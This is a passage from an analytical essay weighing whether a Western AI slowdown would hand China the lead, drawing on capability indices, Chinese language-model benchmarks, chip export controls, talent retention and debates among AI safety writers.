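Grace's account of how people dismissed slowing AI is the most detailed available, and China has a fairly small part in it. She parodies years of conversation in a short dialogue, in which some people announce that AI might kill everyone and set out to prevent this by designing a perfectly good, godlike AI. They give up after 15 years. When someone asks whether they might try to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they are not delusional.

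Her essay lists eighteen reasons and motives for not pursuing a slowdown. The first is the arms race, with reckless companies as well as foreign countries. Another is that a worldwide agreement looks hopeless because some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to," and China is an obvious candidate. Most of the rest have nothing to do with China. People thought that regulators would not understand AI, or that safety research would go better once dangerous systems were close. Some hoped to live long enough to benefit from AI. Others found the work fascinating or disliked sounding like Luddites.

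Some people thought that faster AI might be safer overall. Grace quotes Nick Beckstead, a researcher in the community, who argued in 2015 that advanced AI could protect humanity from other catastrophes, so getting it sooner might shorten the time humanity was exposed to them. She had not heard this argument recently, but one reply to Borlaug's post mentioned people who had thought hard about safety and still preferred AI to come soon, before humanity harmed itself in some other way.

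Counting reasons does not measure how much each one mattered. A better test is to imagine that China had no AI industry. DeepMind and OpenAI would still have worried about Facebook. Safety researchers would still have had friends at the AI companies, and many would have expected, as Byrnes did, that regulation would fail because everyone likes new technology. The community probably would not have started campaigning for a slowdown. China mattered most to the case for regulation, because an American law could have constrained Facebook but not China.

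Some people may also have cited strategic reasons when their real reasons were more personal. The same reply to Borlaug described asking a safety researcher at a major AI company about the view that speeding up AI research was bad. The researcher looked frightened, swallowed, and said it was hard to think about because it might lead to conflict with colleagues. Someone in that position might well find it easier to talk about China. Grace also had the impression that people moved toward her view as she argued with them, which suggests some did not hold their reasons very firmly.

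On the other hand, the written record probably understates how often people raised the objection. Much of the debate took place in conversation, and the people most likely to think about China were the least likely to post. The commenter who made the objection "unoriginally" also said that policy specialists seldom posted their ideas on the forums, because they were busy and the ideas were still rough. Those who worked in Washington had another reason to be discreet, because people there who say that AI will be enormously powerful but that America need not hurry to beat China may not be invited back.

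Later recollections conflict. In late 2024, one participant in a forum discussion recalled that effective altruists had been much keener on beating China a few years earlier, and thought this had been the mainstream position just before ChatGPT. Another did not remember it that way, and suggested this was because they had spent more time among people who expected AI to kill everyone. Both recollections could be accurate, since people who expect AGI to be fatal have little reason to care who builds it.

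The China objection was one of several reasons why the community did not campaign to slow AI, and probably not the decisive one for most members. It probably mattered most to people who worked on policy, particularly from about 2020. The broader worry that somebody less careful would take over was much more common, and for years the people who raised it usually had an American company in mind.

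## How far behind Chinese AI was

The China objection assumed that China was close enough behind the West to take the lead if the West slowed down. In the late 2010s, many people expected China to lead soon even if nobody slowed down. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian 2019) described this as the conventional wisdom. The article was about Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, who had been reading and translating the Chinese sources and thought this view was wrong.

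### Why China looked close

The Chinese government had announced that it meant to lead. In the 2017 plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council set targets for three dates:

- By 2020, Chinese AI would be in step with the most advanced countries, with a core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion).
- By 2025, China would make major breakthroughs in theory and lead the world in some technologies, with a core industry of more than 400 billion yuan.
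- By 2030, China would be the world's primary center of AI innovation, with a core industry of more than 1 trillion yuan.

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) compared these targets with the size of the industry. One market research firm expected China's core AI companies to produce output worth about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target required them to grow tenfold in three years.

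However, the plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading researchers. Its goal of drawing level by 2020 also implied that China was behind in 2017.

DeepMind's AlphaGo helps explain the urgency. Go comes from China, and two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called the program's victory over Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Ding reports that officials immediately began to reconsider their AI strategy, and that Chinese military thinkers met the next month to discuss what the match meant for command decisions. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, the government banned media outlets from covering it. These reactions are good evidence that China's leaders cared about AI, but they were alarmed by a foreign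 program that China had no equivalent to.

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor who had once run Google's business in China, made the best-known case for Chinese strength in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee argued that researchers had already made the great discovery in AI, deep learning (training large, many-layered networks on a lot of data), and that the remaining work was to apply it. He thought this would take data, tough entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a helpful government, and that China had all of these. He expected the handful of brilliant researchers in American laboratories to matter less than they used to.

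This was a reasonable argument in 2018, and it suited face recognition, delivery apps and self-driving cars. But it depended on few big discoveries being left to make, and Lee thought AGI was a long way off, so his book is weak evidence about who would have won a race to build AGI.

### Ding's index

Ding tried to measure the gap with his AI Potential Index, published in March 2018, which scores a country from 0 to 100 by its share of the world's AI capabilities. He divided those capabilities into four "drivers": hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he found one or more quantities he could measure in both countries and averaged them.

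| Driver | Measure | China's share of world | US share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| | Funding for makers of FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| | *Driver score* | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20% | 5.5% |
| | *Driver score* | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
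| | *Driver score* | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding for AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| | *Driver score* | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index** | Average of the four scores | **17** | **33** |

China led only in data, but some people thought data would decide the contest. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, called it the "primary means of production." Ding used the index to calculate how much more data would have to count for the two countries to draw level. He multiplied the data score by a factor and divided the other three scores by the same factor, and the countries drew level when the factor was about 2.29. Data would then count 2.29 × 2.29, or a little over five, times as much as each of the other drivers, though Ding cautiously wrote "over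 four times."

He also called the index a first cut and said that the exact numbers mattered less than their relative sizes. He could use only quantities with reliable figures for both countries, which excluded things nobody can measure, such as the quality of a country's data or the genius of its best researchers. He weighted the four drivers equally as a starting assumption. Some of the inputs were also disputed. One report put total investment at $2.6 billion for Chinese AI companies and $17.2 billion for American ones, while another put the totals at $9.6 billion and $14.8 billion.

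Two of his measures look worse in hindsight, and both made China look stronger than it was. The hardware score leaves out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers mostly use to train AI. Ding noted elsewhere in the report that four of the ten top American chipmakers specialized in GPUs and none of the ten top Chinese ones did. The number of phone users is a good indicator of how much shopping and location data a country's companies can collect, but language models learn mainly from written text.

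A score of 17 against 33 also can't be converted into a lag in years. A country with half the capabilities might be six months behind or ten years behind, depending on how easily it can copy. The index is good evidence against the claim that China was already winning, which was Ding's main target, but it can't be used to work out how long the West could slow down without losing its lead.

### Why the counts disagreed

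In June 2019 Ding testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress. He said that China produced more AI papers and patents than the United States, but of lower quality. Chinese AI papers from 2016 received 15 percent fewer citations than the world average, and American ones received 83 percent more. On a narrow count of AI experts, China had 2 percent of the world's total and the United States had 41 percent.

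This gap is much larger than the one in his own index, where China has half as many experts as the United States. The index used a count from the Chinese company Tencent of people who work at AI companies, including engineers who adapt known methods to new products. A narrower count leaves out most of these engineers, and the American lead grows from 2:1 to 20:1.

The same thing happens with almost any measure of AI. The 2017 plan's target for 2030 is 1 trillion yuan for "core" AI and ten times that for related industries, such as smart vehicles and robots. China comes out level or ahead on counts of patents, startups, cameras and robots, but far behind on counts of the most cited papers and the best laboratories. Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt used the first kind of measure in their 2020 report *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* An article in China Leadership Monitor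 criticizes them for dwelling on China's growing competence in research and development, which it describes as a misleading guide to national strength.

Ding came to prefer measuring how widely a country puts its technology to use. In September 2023, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that by this standard China was far from being a science and technology superpower. Widespread use matters a great deal for economic growth but less for the China objection, since a country with thousands of backward factories could still have one laboratory capable of building AGI.

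The narrow counts are the better guide to who would reach AGI first if nobody slowed down. If the leaders stopped, however, a follower would first need people who could reproduce the leaders' existing work, and China had many of them. Ding himself wrote in 2018 that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world. China would need the rarer kind of talent once it had caught up and had nobody left to copy.

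### The language models of 2021 and 2022

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that could perform many tasks from a few examples. Several Chinese groups set out to match it, which gave a more direct test of how far behind Chinese AI was. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. The table compares the best-known large ones with GPT-3. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

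| Model | Main developers | Date | Parameters | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 1 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab | April 2021 | 207 billion | About 0.2 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Not published |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | About 1.1 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 260 billion | Between 0.13 and 1 |
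| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu | August 2022 | 130 billion | About 1 |

Parameter counts alone are a misleading measure of China's progress. China overtook the United States on that measure within a year, but Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, called their model under-trained. They trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips, moved half of the chips to other experiments partway through, and stopped after about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. The model was still improving when they stopped. They reported that people would accept roughly 90 percent of its poems, summaries and stories, but their benchmark tables cover only two smaller versions, the larger of which had 13 billion parameters.

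Their experience also counts against the idea that China's data would give it an advantage. They knew of only three collections of Chinese text larger than 100 gigabytes, and none was big enough. They had to build their own by filtering 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes.

Wu Dao 2.0 caused the most excitement. It had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and the English-language press called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao give several reasons to discount this. Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models for language, images and other tasks, although news reports implied it was a single system. Its developers said it had set records on nine benchmarks, but they may have worded the test questions differently from the people who tested GPT-3. They also never published a paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could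 not check what it could do.

The parameter count was also less impressive than it sounded, because the developers used a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model consists of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token, so developers can add parameters with little extra compute. In May 2021 the Chinese company Alibaba trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3, using less than 2 percent of GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 uses every parameter on every token, so comparing the two kinds of model by parameter count is misleading.

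ERNIE 3.0 Titan was a more conventional model, and its developers tested it thoroughly, though mostly on Chinese tasks and against other Chinese models. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) reports that the model sorted news headlines by topic with 72.6 percent accuracy without being shown examples, compared with 60.3 percent for the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α. Results like these show that Chinese models were improving but give little indication of how far behind American ones they were. Even the amount of compute used to train ERNIE 3.0 Titan is uncertain, because Ding and Xiao give a figure about equal to GPT-3's in their text but one less than a seventh as large in their table.

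GLM-130B is the most useful of these models for estimating the gap, because its makers released it openly and tested it in English. Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained it between May and July 2022 on 96 servers with eight American-designed GPUs each (*GLM-130B*, 2022). It scored 44.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It also beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters, on all 12 Chinese tasks the researchers tried.

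GLM-130B did much less well against the newest American models. Google had announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. On a collection of 24 difficult tasks, GLM-130B scored 13.3 and PaLM 8.1 when neither was given an example first. With one example, GLM-130B scored 14.9 and PaLM 37.8. GLM-130B's makers attributed its higher score without examples partly to the instructions for other tasks they had included in its training. They guessed that PaLM improved so much more with one example because Google had better and more varied data.

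### The lead in late 2022

GLM-130B and GPT-3 are unusually easy to compare because they took almost the same amount of compute to train, according to a common rule of thumb that estimates the number of computing operations by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six. A Chinese university and a startup built GLM-130B, which performed about as well as GPT-3 and came out 27 months later.

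Ding and Xiao thought the gap was smaller. They wrote that the performance of top Chinese models was "not far behind" the best in the West, citing the models' size and their performance on English tests. For the reasons above, size is weak evidence, and Ding and Xiao themselves noted that DeepMind's Chinchilla model had since shown that more training data may matter as much as more parameters. On the English tests, an earlier Baidu model, ERNIE 3.0, set a record in July 2021 on SuperGLUE, which measures comprehension. But developers generally tuned their models to SuperGLUE's tasks, whereas GPT-3 was remarkable for what it could do without such tuning.

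Their case is stronger for images. In May 2021 researchers at Tsinghua, Alibaba and the Beijing Academy released CogView, which generates images from written descriptions. They reported that it did better than DALL-E, which OpenAI had announced only that January.

Two years may also be too low an estimate. GLM-130B matched the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had improved considerably since 2020. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the month GLM-130B came out, but did not release GPT-4 until the following March. Some Chinese groups could not get enough compute to carry out their plans. Alibaba, for example, intended to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35.

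A fair estimate is that Chinese general-purpose language models were about two years behind in late 2022, though anything from eighteen months to three years is plausible. Chinese chatbots reached the public later than the technology alone would suggest. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* reports that the first eight approved models became publicly available only in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT, and attributes the delay to heavy state regulation.

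A two-year gap is much smaller than the eight-year gap in Alexander's made-up example. A six-month American pause would still have left the United States well ahead. A three-year pause would have lost the lead if Chinese developers could have kept up their pace without new American chips and research. On capability, the objection was therefore strong against the long or indefinite halts that some people in the community had in mind, but weak against short ones.

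### DeepSeek and the gap since

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and American Affairs describes the release as a surprise to the United States.

Estimates since then have put the gap at months. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, a 2026 article from a Washington think tank, cites researchers who found that R1 matched the most advanced American models in February 2025. They now put Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese counterpart. That lead is hard to convert into time, because two models that get most questions right can have similar scores but very different abilities. In Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood of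 the America First Policy Institute says that until recently people generally considered China about seven months behind. He adds that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

The gap in hardware is still large. In Foreign Affairs in 2026, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl wrote that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent. With seven times as much compute, American companies can train larger models and serve many more customers. China therefore remains well behind in some important ways, even with a lag of only seven months. But because the lag is that short, a West that slowed down for a year in 2026 would have much less room to spare than it had in 2022.

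### The 2025 quarrel

DeepSeek's success led to an argument on LessWrong about whether the community had been fooling itself. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* (2025) accuses prominent members of consistently underestimating China and then refusing to admit it. It cites several predictions as evidence. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company in London, had said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries." Another forum user had written that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing with the United States to build AGI.

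Leahy answered that he had made the remark on a podcast two years earlier, when only American organizations were driving the race to AGI, and that others had since joined it. A writer with the username Garrison said the post had quoted him out of context. He had pointed out that a 793-page government report contained no evidence for one commissioner's claim that China was racing toward AGI. He thought DeepSeek's models were impressive but had not surpassed the best American ones.

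Another participant defended the predictions in general, saying that China was a fast follower and that surely everyone had expected that. The post's author replied that Chinese companies were now giving away models about as good as the best American ones, and that safety advocates had long called such releases dangerous.

The author was right that Leahy's remark was wrong about the future, even if it was fair when he made it. And if some people saw no appreciable risk at all, fast following can't have been obvious to everyone. But the post conflates several claims. China can be good at AI without trying to build AGI, and the quotation from Yudkowsky concerned what kind of AI the Chinese Communist Party would want. One reply separated these issues well. It granted that people had wrongly thought Chinese AI was too far behind to matter and had not expected it to be so open. But it said DeepSeek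 had not proved the author's further claim that slowing down in the West is useless because China won't follow.

Some arguments in the thread repeated mistakes from 2021. One commenter quoted someone who insisted that China had never been significantly behind, on the grounds that Wu Dao had the most parameters.

Most of the predictions in the post date from after 2022, so they are weak evidence of what people believed when the community was deciding not to campaign for a slowdown. By 2023 some people were openly calling for a pause, and this gave them a reason, which few had before, to play down Chinese capabilities.

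Several earlier judgments have held up. Ding wrote in 2018 that catching up in AI hardware might take China a long time, "if it happens at all," and eight years later it had not caught up. He was also right that Chinese researchers quickly reproduced other people's advances. Yudkowsky's 2022 prediction that others would soon catch up with the leading developer is at least consistent with how quickly Chinese groups have reproduced American models. CSET's early view that Chinese AI was weaker than Washington believed fits the evidence from GLM-130B.

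Lee's prediction that data would favor China did not hold for language models, though his confidence in Chinese engineers looks more justified after DeepSeek. The American lead shrank from about two years in 2022 to months by early 2025, while American companies were going as fast as they could, so anyone who had thought it secure was also wrong.

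## Whether a Western slowdown would have slowed China too

Alexander wrote in 2022 that American regulations don't affect China. Grace restated the worry more cautiously, saying that a slowdown would "disproportionately slow down progress in the US." If every year of American delay also delayed China by six months, the American lead would shrink half as fast as it would on Alexander's account, and the West could slow down for twice as long before losing it.

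Before 2023, Chinese AI depended on the West in three main ways. Its developers used imported chips, and China's chip factories used imported machines. Developers also built on research and software that Western groups had published, and many of the best Chinese researchers had trained or worked abroad.

### Chips and the machines that make them

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a CSET brief, estimated how much each country contributes to the value of the world's chips. American companies contributed 39 percent, Chinese companies 6 percent, and companies in Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea 53 percent. China did best at assembling and packaging finished chips, the easiest part of the business to enter.

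The gap was wider for AI than these totals suggest. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, dominated the market for the most powerful GPUs, and China's share was below 1 percent. China's only significant GPU company had sales of $36 million in 2019 and sold largely to the military.

Chinese factories could not easily make up the difference. Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines for this, and the Dutch government already refused to let it export them to China. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, put China's most advanced chip production three generations and six years behind the world's best, and China produced very little even at that level.

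Chinese language models also depended on foreign chip technology. Ding and Xiao studied 26 of them and found explicit reports of training without Nvidia GPUs for only three. Huawei trained PanGu-α on its own Ascend 910 chips, but according to Khan and colleagues, a Taiwanese company manufactured those chips, and Huawei's designs used technology licensed from the British company Arm.

China's dependence on foreign chips did not mean that a Western slowdown would have slowed China too. If American laboratories had stopped training larger models in 2022, Nvidia would have kept making GPUs and, with less demand at home, would have had more to sell in China. To slow China through chips, governments had to restrict its access to them, which they could do with or without a slowdown at home.

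### Published research and software

If Western developers had stopped making discoveries, Chinese developers would have had fewer to copy. In 2022 they could read a new Google or DeepMind paper as soon as anyone else could. They also used American tools. In *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions*, Hu and Soo describe a Shanghai startup whose engineers chose two free software libraries, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, to build their AI systems.

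Work that has already been published stays available during a slowdown. MERICS notes that export controls cannot target open-source libraries. If the West had paused in 2022, Chinese developers would still have had those libraries and several years of papers to work through.

Western labs also used ideas from China. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) traces the history of ResNet, a 2015 technique that lets developers build neural networks with many more layers. Between 2014 and July 2019, the ResNet paper was the most cited in any academic field, and DeepMind used the technique in AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. All four ResNet researchers had earned their degrees at Chinese universities, and none appears to have lived or worked outside China before publishing the paper.

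So researchers in China could do more than copy. But these four did the work at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, which MacroPolo describes as perhaps the most important institution in the growth of Chinese AI. Its former staff include Alibaba's chief technology officer and a president of Baidu. The lead author of the ResNet paper moved to Facebook in California, and the other three joined or founded Chinese startups. An American company had therefore helped train people who could later do original work without it.

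### People trained abroad

In *Are you really in a race?* (May 2022), Belfield cited CSET's research to temper talk of an AI race. He wrote that over 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intend to stay there and generally do.

Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham (2020), in *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates*, used an annual government survey of everyone who receives a doctorate from an American university. Among Chinese students who graduated in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between 2012 and 2017, 87 percent intended to stay in the United States, down from 95 percent in the early 2000s. In computer science, the rate was still nearly 95 percent in 2016 and 2017.

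Most graduates followed through on the plans they had reported in the survey. CSET found that about 90 percent of the Chinese citizens who completed such doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in February 2017.

Later data show the same pattern. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up 100 leading researchers from China who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, so even a few returning researchers can be enough to give a country a leading laboratory.

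These figures leave out the growing number of people who never went abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang report that Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the sampled authors at a top AI conference in 2019 and 28 percent in 2022. The American share fell from 59 to 42 percent.

A high stay rate is good evidence that China was not drawing talent away from American laboratories, but weaker evidence about what would have happened in a slowdown. CSET found that foreign AI graduates stay in the United States mainly for professional reasons. If American laboratories had stopped doing the most ambitious work, some of those reasons would have disappeared, and a Chinese researcher who wanted to keep building larger models might have gone home to do it. A slowdown could therefore have helped China gain researchers, even as it left China with less Western research to build on.

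### Catching up and overtaking

The China objection is that China would take the lead if the West slowed down, which requires more than closing the gap. A pure fast follower can close the gap during a Western pause by copying published Western work, but it stalls once it has nothing left to copy. An independent rival keeps advancing and overtakes the West if the pause lasts longer than the West's lead.

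The table shows when each side would build superintelligence, starting from Alexander's made-up dates of 2040 for OpenAI and 2048 for China. It assumes that every Western developer stops advancing in 2030 and that a follower takes a year to copy a year's progress.

| Western pause | The West | China as an independent rival | China as a pure fast follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2048 | 2048 |
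| 4 years | 2044 | 2048 | 2048 |
| 8 years | 2048 | 2048 | 2048, just after the West |
| 12 years | 2052 | 2048 | 2052, just after the West |

Suppose the West pauses in 2030, when China is eight years behind, and resumes in 2042. If China only follows the West, it catches up in 2038 and then waits four years for the West to resume. If China advances independently, it keeps going during those four years and wins, but it would still finish second if the pause were shorter than eight years.

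This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and real developers fall somewhere between the two types. Chinese laboratories with nothing left to copy would probably have tried some research of their own, and the history of ResNet suggests some of it would have worked.

The West can also stay first and still lose much of the benefit of its lead. A four-year pause in the table cuts that lead from eight years to four, which halves the time the West has to test a dangerous system before China has one too. After a 12-year pause, the West is still first, but China is right behind and the race dynamic is at its worst. In return, the world gets extra years of alignment research before anyone builds superintelligence.

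Whether that is a good trade depends on when researchers can do useful work. If they can solve alignment in advance, the years before superintelligence are as valuable as the years after it. But if the worst problems appear only in very advanced systems, as Anthropic suspected, a long lead at the end is more valuable, which is a reason to worry about even a short pause.

### The export controls of October 2022

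On October 7, 2022, the US government acted to slow China directly rather than rely on it to fall behind by itself. New rules required a license to sell China chips that exceeded certain limits on computing power and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. The rules covered Nvidia's A100, the GPU that Tsinghua and Zhipu had used to train GLM-130B that summer. They also restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get permission before helping Chinese factories make such chips.

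This was harsher than what CSET's Khan had recommended in January 2021. Khan wanted strict controls on chipmaking machines to keep China dependent on foreign chips. He thought the United States and its allies should then "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses" and withhold them only from dangerous or abusive projects. A country that still sells chips can threaten to stop, so the United States used much of its leverage at once when it restricted the best chips for every Chinese buyer.

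Supporters in the AI safety community got the controls sooner than some had expected. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the community, wrote a scenario in which chip sanctions arrived in 2024. Others later worried that the controls might tempt China to blockade Taiwan, since cutting off the island's chip factories would quickly deprive America of chips too.

The China objection assumes that a slowdown would restrict only the West. The October 2022 chip controls weaken it because they restrict China instead. A government could limit China's access to chips while slowing AI at home, and its lead might stay about the same. Since the controls were introduced, anyone making the objection has needed to explain why this would not work.

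The first of two good replies is that China could still get advanced chips despite the export controls. Nvidia soon designed a version of the A100 for China that exchanged data slowly enough to be legal, and the United States did not close that loophole until October 2023. This may be why Alexander dates the controls to 2023 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He writes that companies such as DeepSeek have since trained their models mainly on American chips that they stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in, often through Singapore and Malaysia.

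Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that show how much smuggling and direct chip sales could reduce the American lead in new compute. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if it also allowed the direct sales that Nvidia was seeking in late 2025, it would add about twice as much.

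The other reply is that controls push China to become independent. China already wanted its own chip industry and was spending about $15 billion a year to subsidize it, but the controls made this goal more urgent. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035, and perhaps to pull ahead after that because it builds factories and power plants so well. A Western pause beginning in 2022 could therefore have relied on the chip controls for some years, but not indefinitely, because a long pause would give China time to finish building its own chip industry.

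The results so far are mixed. MERICS (2025), a Berlin institute that studies China, reported in July 2025 that Chinese AI chips still performed worse than Nvidia's and that hardware problems were holding back wider use of AI, even as Chinese models closed in on American ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional commission on China, likewise describes laboratories working close to the frontier despite significant shortages of compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the gap between the two countries' models has ranged from four to 14 months, according to The Decoder.

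The chip export controls did not stop China from catching up. They may still have slowed it, since nobody knows how good DeepSeek's models would be if the company could buy as many GPUs as it wanted. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that access to chips is the company's biggest obstacle.

### How much safety rules would cost

Most proposed safety rules would slow AI much less than a pause would. In his 2025 essay, Alexander weighs a 1 or 2 percent increase in training costs against America's tenfold advantage in compute.

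He gets the lower figure by pricing the tests that the rules require, such as checking whether a model can hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do this kind of work, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he guesses that OpenAI would spend $25 million, or 0.1 percent of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 percent. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which safety advocates would probably ask for next.

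Alexander thinks China accepts being a year or two behind on models because it hopes to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. He therefore worries more about laws like Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to check it for discrimination every year. Such a law slows the use of AI, where China is strong, while safety testing affects the training of models, where America could lose some of its lead and still be ahead.

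Rohit Krishnan, a technology essayist, agreed with most of these points but rejected the conclusion. Krishnan's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), mainly objects that Alexander counts only the burdens that are easy to see. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than that. Rules make teams wait for each other, and they may deter the young researchers laboratories most want to hire.

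Krishnan also doubts that China will stay a fast follower. It leads in electric cars, solar panels and 5G, and its government has often moved huge amounts of money toward new priorities. Any argument that relies on China's current lack of interest in AGI could therefore fail quickly.

Krishnan is probably right that 1 percent is too low an estimate of the cost, though the example of Facebook's lawyers is an impression, not a measurement. But the estimate could be much too low without changing the result. If safety rules added 20 percent to the cost of training, a tenfold advantage would still be more than eightfold.

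Delay is the more serious problem. If the tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as Alexander estimates, a rule that delayed each new model by a month would use up little of it, but a six-month delay to a single model would use up between a quarter and a half. A cap on the size of training runs, which some safety advocates want, would use up even more, and the loss would grow with every new data center. Alexander's argument works well for the bills he discusses but not for the slowdowns that Grace had in mind.

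### Training on American models' answers

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not let others download their best models, but a rival can still use distillation to copy some of what those models can do. Yusuf Mahmood told the Washington Examiner in 2026 that this was part of the reason the gap had narrowed.

People disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from copying. Alexander described China's strategy as using smuggled chips and stolen American advances to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five. Krishnan answered that espionage and stolen models do not seem to be driving Chinese innovation. Both could be right about their own examples, since a developer can distill a model without stealing it.

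If copying explains most of China's progress, Chinese developers are still largely followers, and a Western slowdown would slow them considerably. Their models would have no better answers to learn from once American models stopped improving. People who say that China is catching up by copying America often also say that America must not slow down, though the first claim weakens the case for the second.

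It seems more likely that copying is only one factor among several, in which case Chinese developers could keep improving their models during a Western pause, though more slowly. A company needs skilled engineers and a good model of its own before it can learn much from another model's answers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot evidently have both. Either way, the claim that a Western slowdown would not slow China at all looks wrong.

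Distillation is less informative about 2022, when OpenAI did not offer its models in China and Chinese developers learned mostly from published papers. Those developers had weaker models and less experience than they do now, so they probably depended more on the West. A Western slowdown in 2022 would have slowed them more than the same slowdown would today.

Western developers who fall behind can also benefit from copying. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are free to download, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American startups already build on Kimi and on Alibaba's Qwen. If China had overtaken a paused West, Western developers could have become the fast followers, at least until the Chinese government decided that its best models were too valuable to give away.

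## Whether China was racing to build AGI

The third premise of the China objection is that China was trying to build AGI and would continue if the West stopped. Alexander's evidence was the Chinese government's wish to lead the world in AI, which is a broader aim than building AGI. Even a government that funds AGI research may not be racing to build it.

China may sprint for AGI. *Are you really in a race?*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, uses the share of GDP that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year, 0.4 percent, as its example of a sprint. China's GDP in 2022 was about $18 trillion, so a sprint on that scale would have cost it roughly $70 billion a year.

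The objection could hold even if China wasn't racing to build AGI, because a country making slow progress would still get there first if its rival stopped for long enough. But the slower China's progress was, the longer the West could have slowed down without losing its lead.

### What China was doing before ChatGPT

The Chinese government clearly wanted the country to lead in AI. Besides the targets in the 2017 plan, Abiri cites a Communist Party study session on October 31, 2018, at which Xi told China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies."

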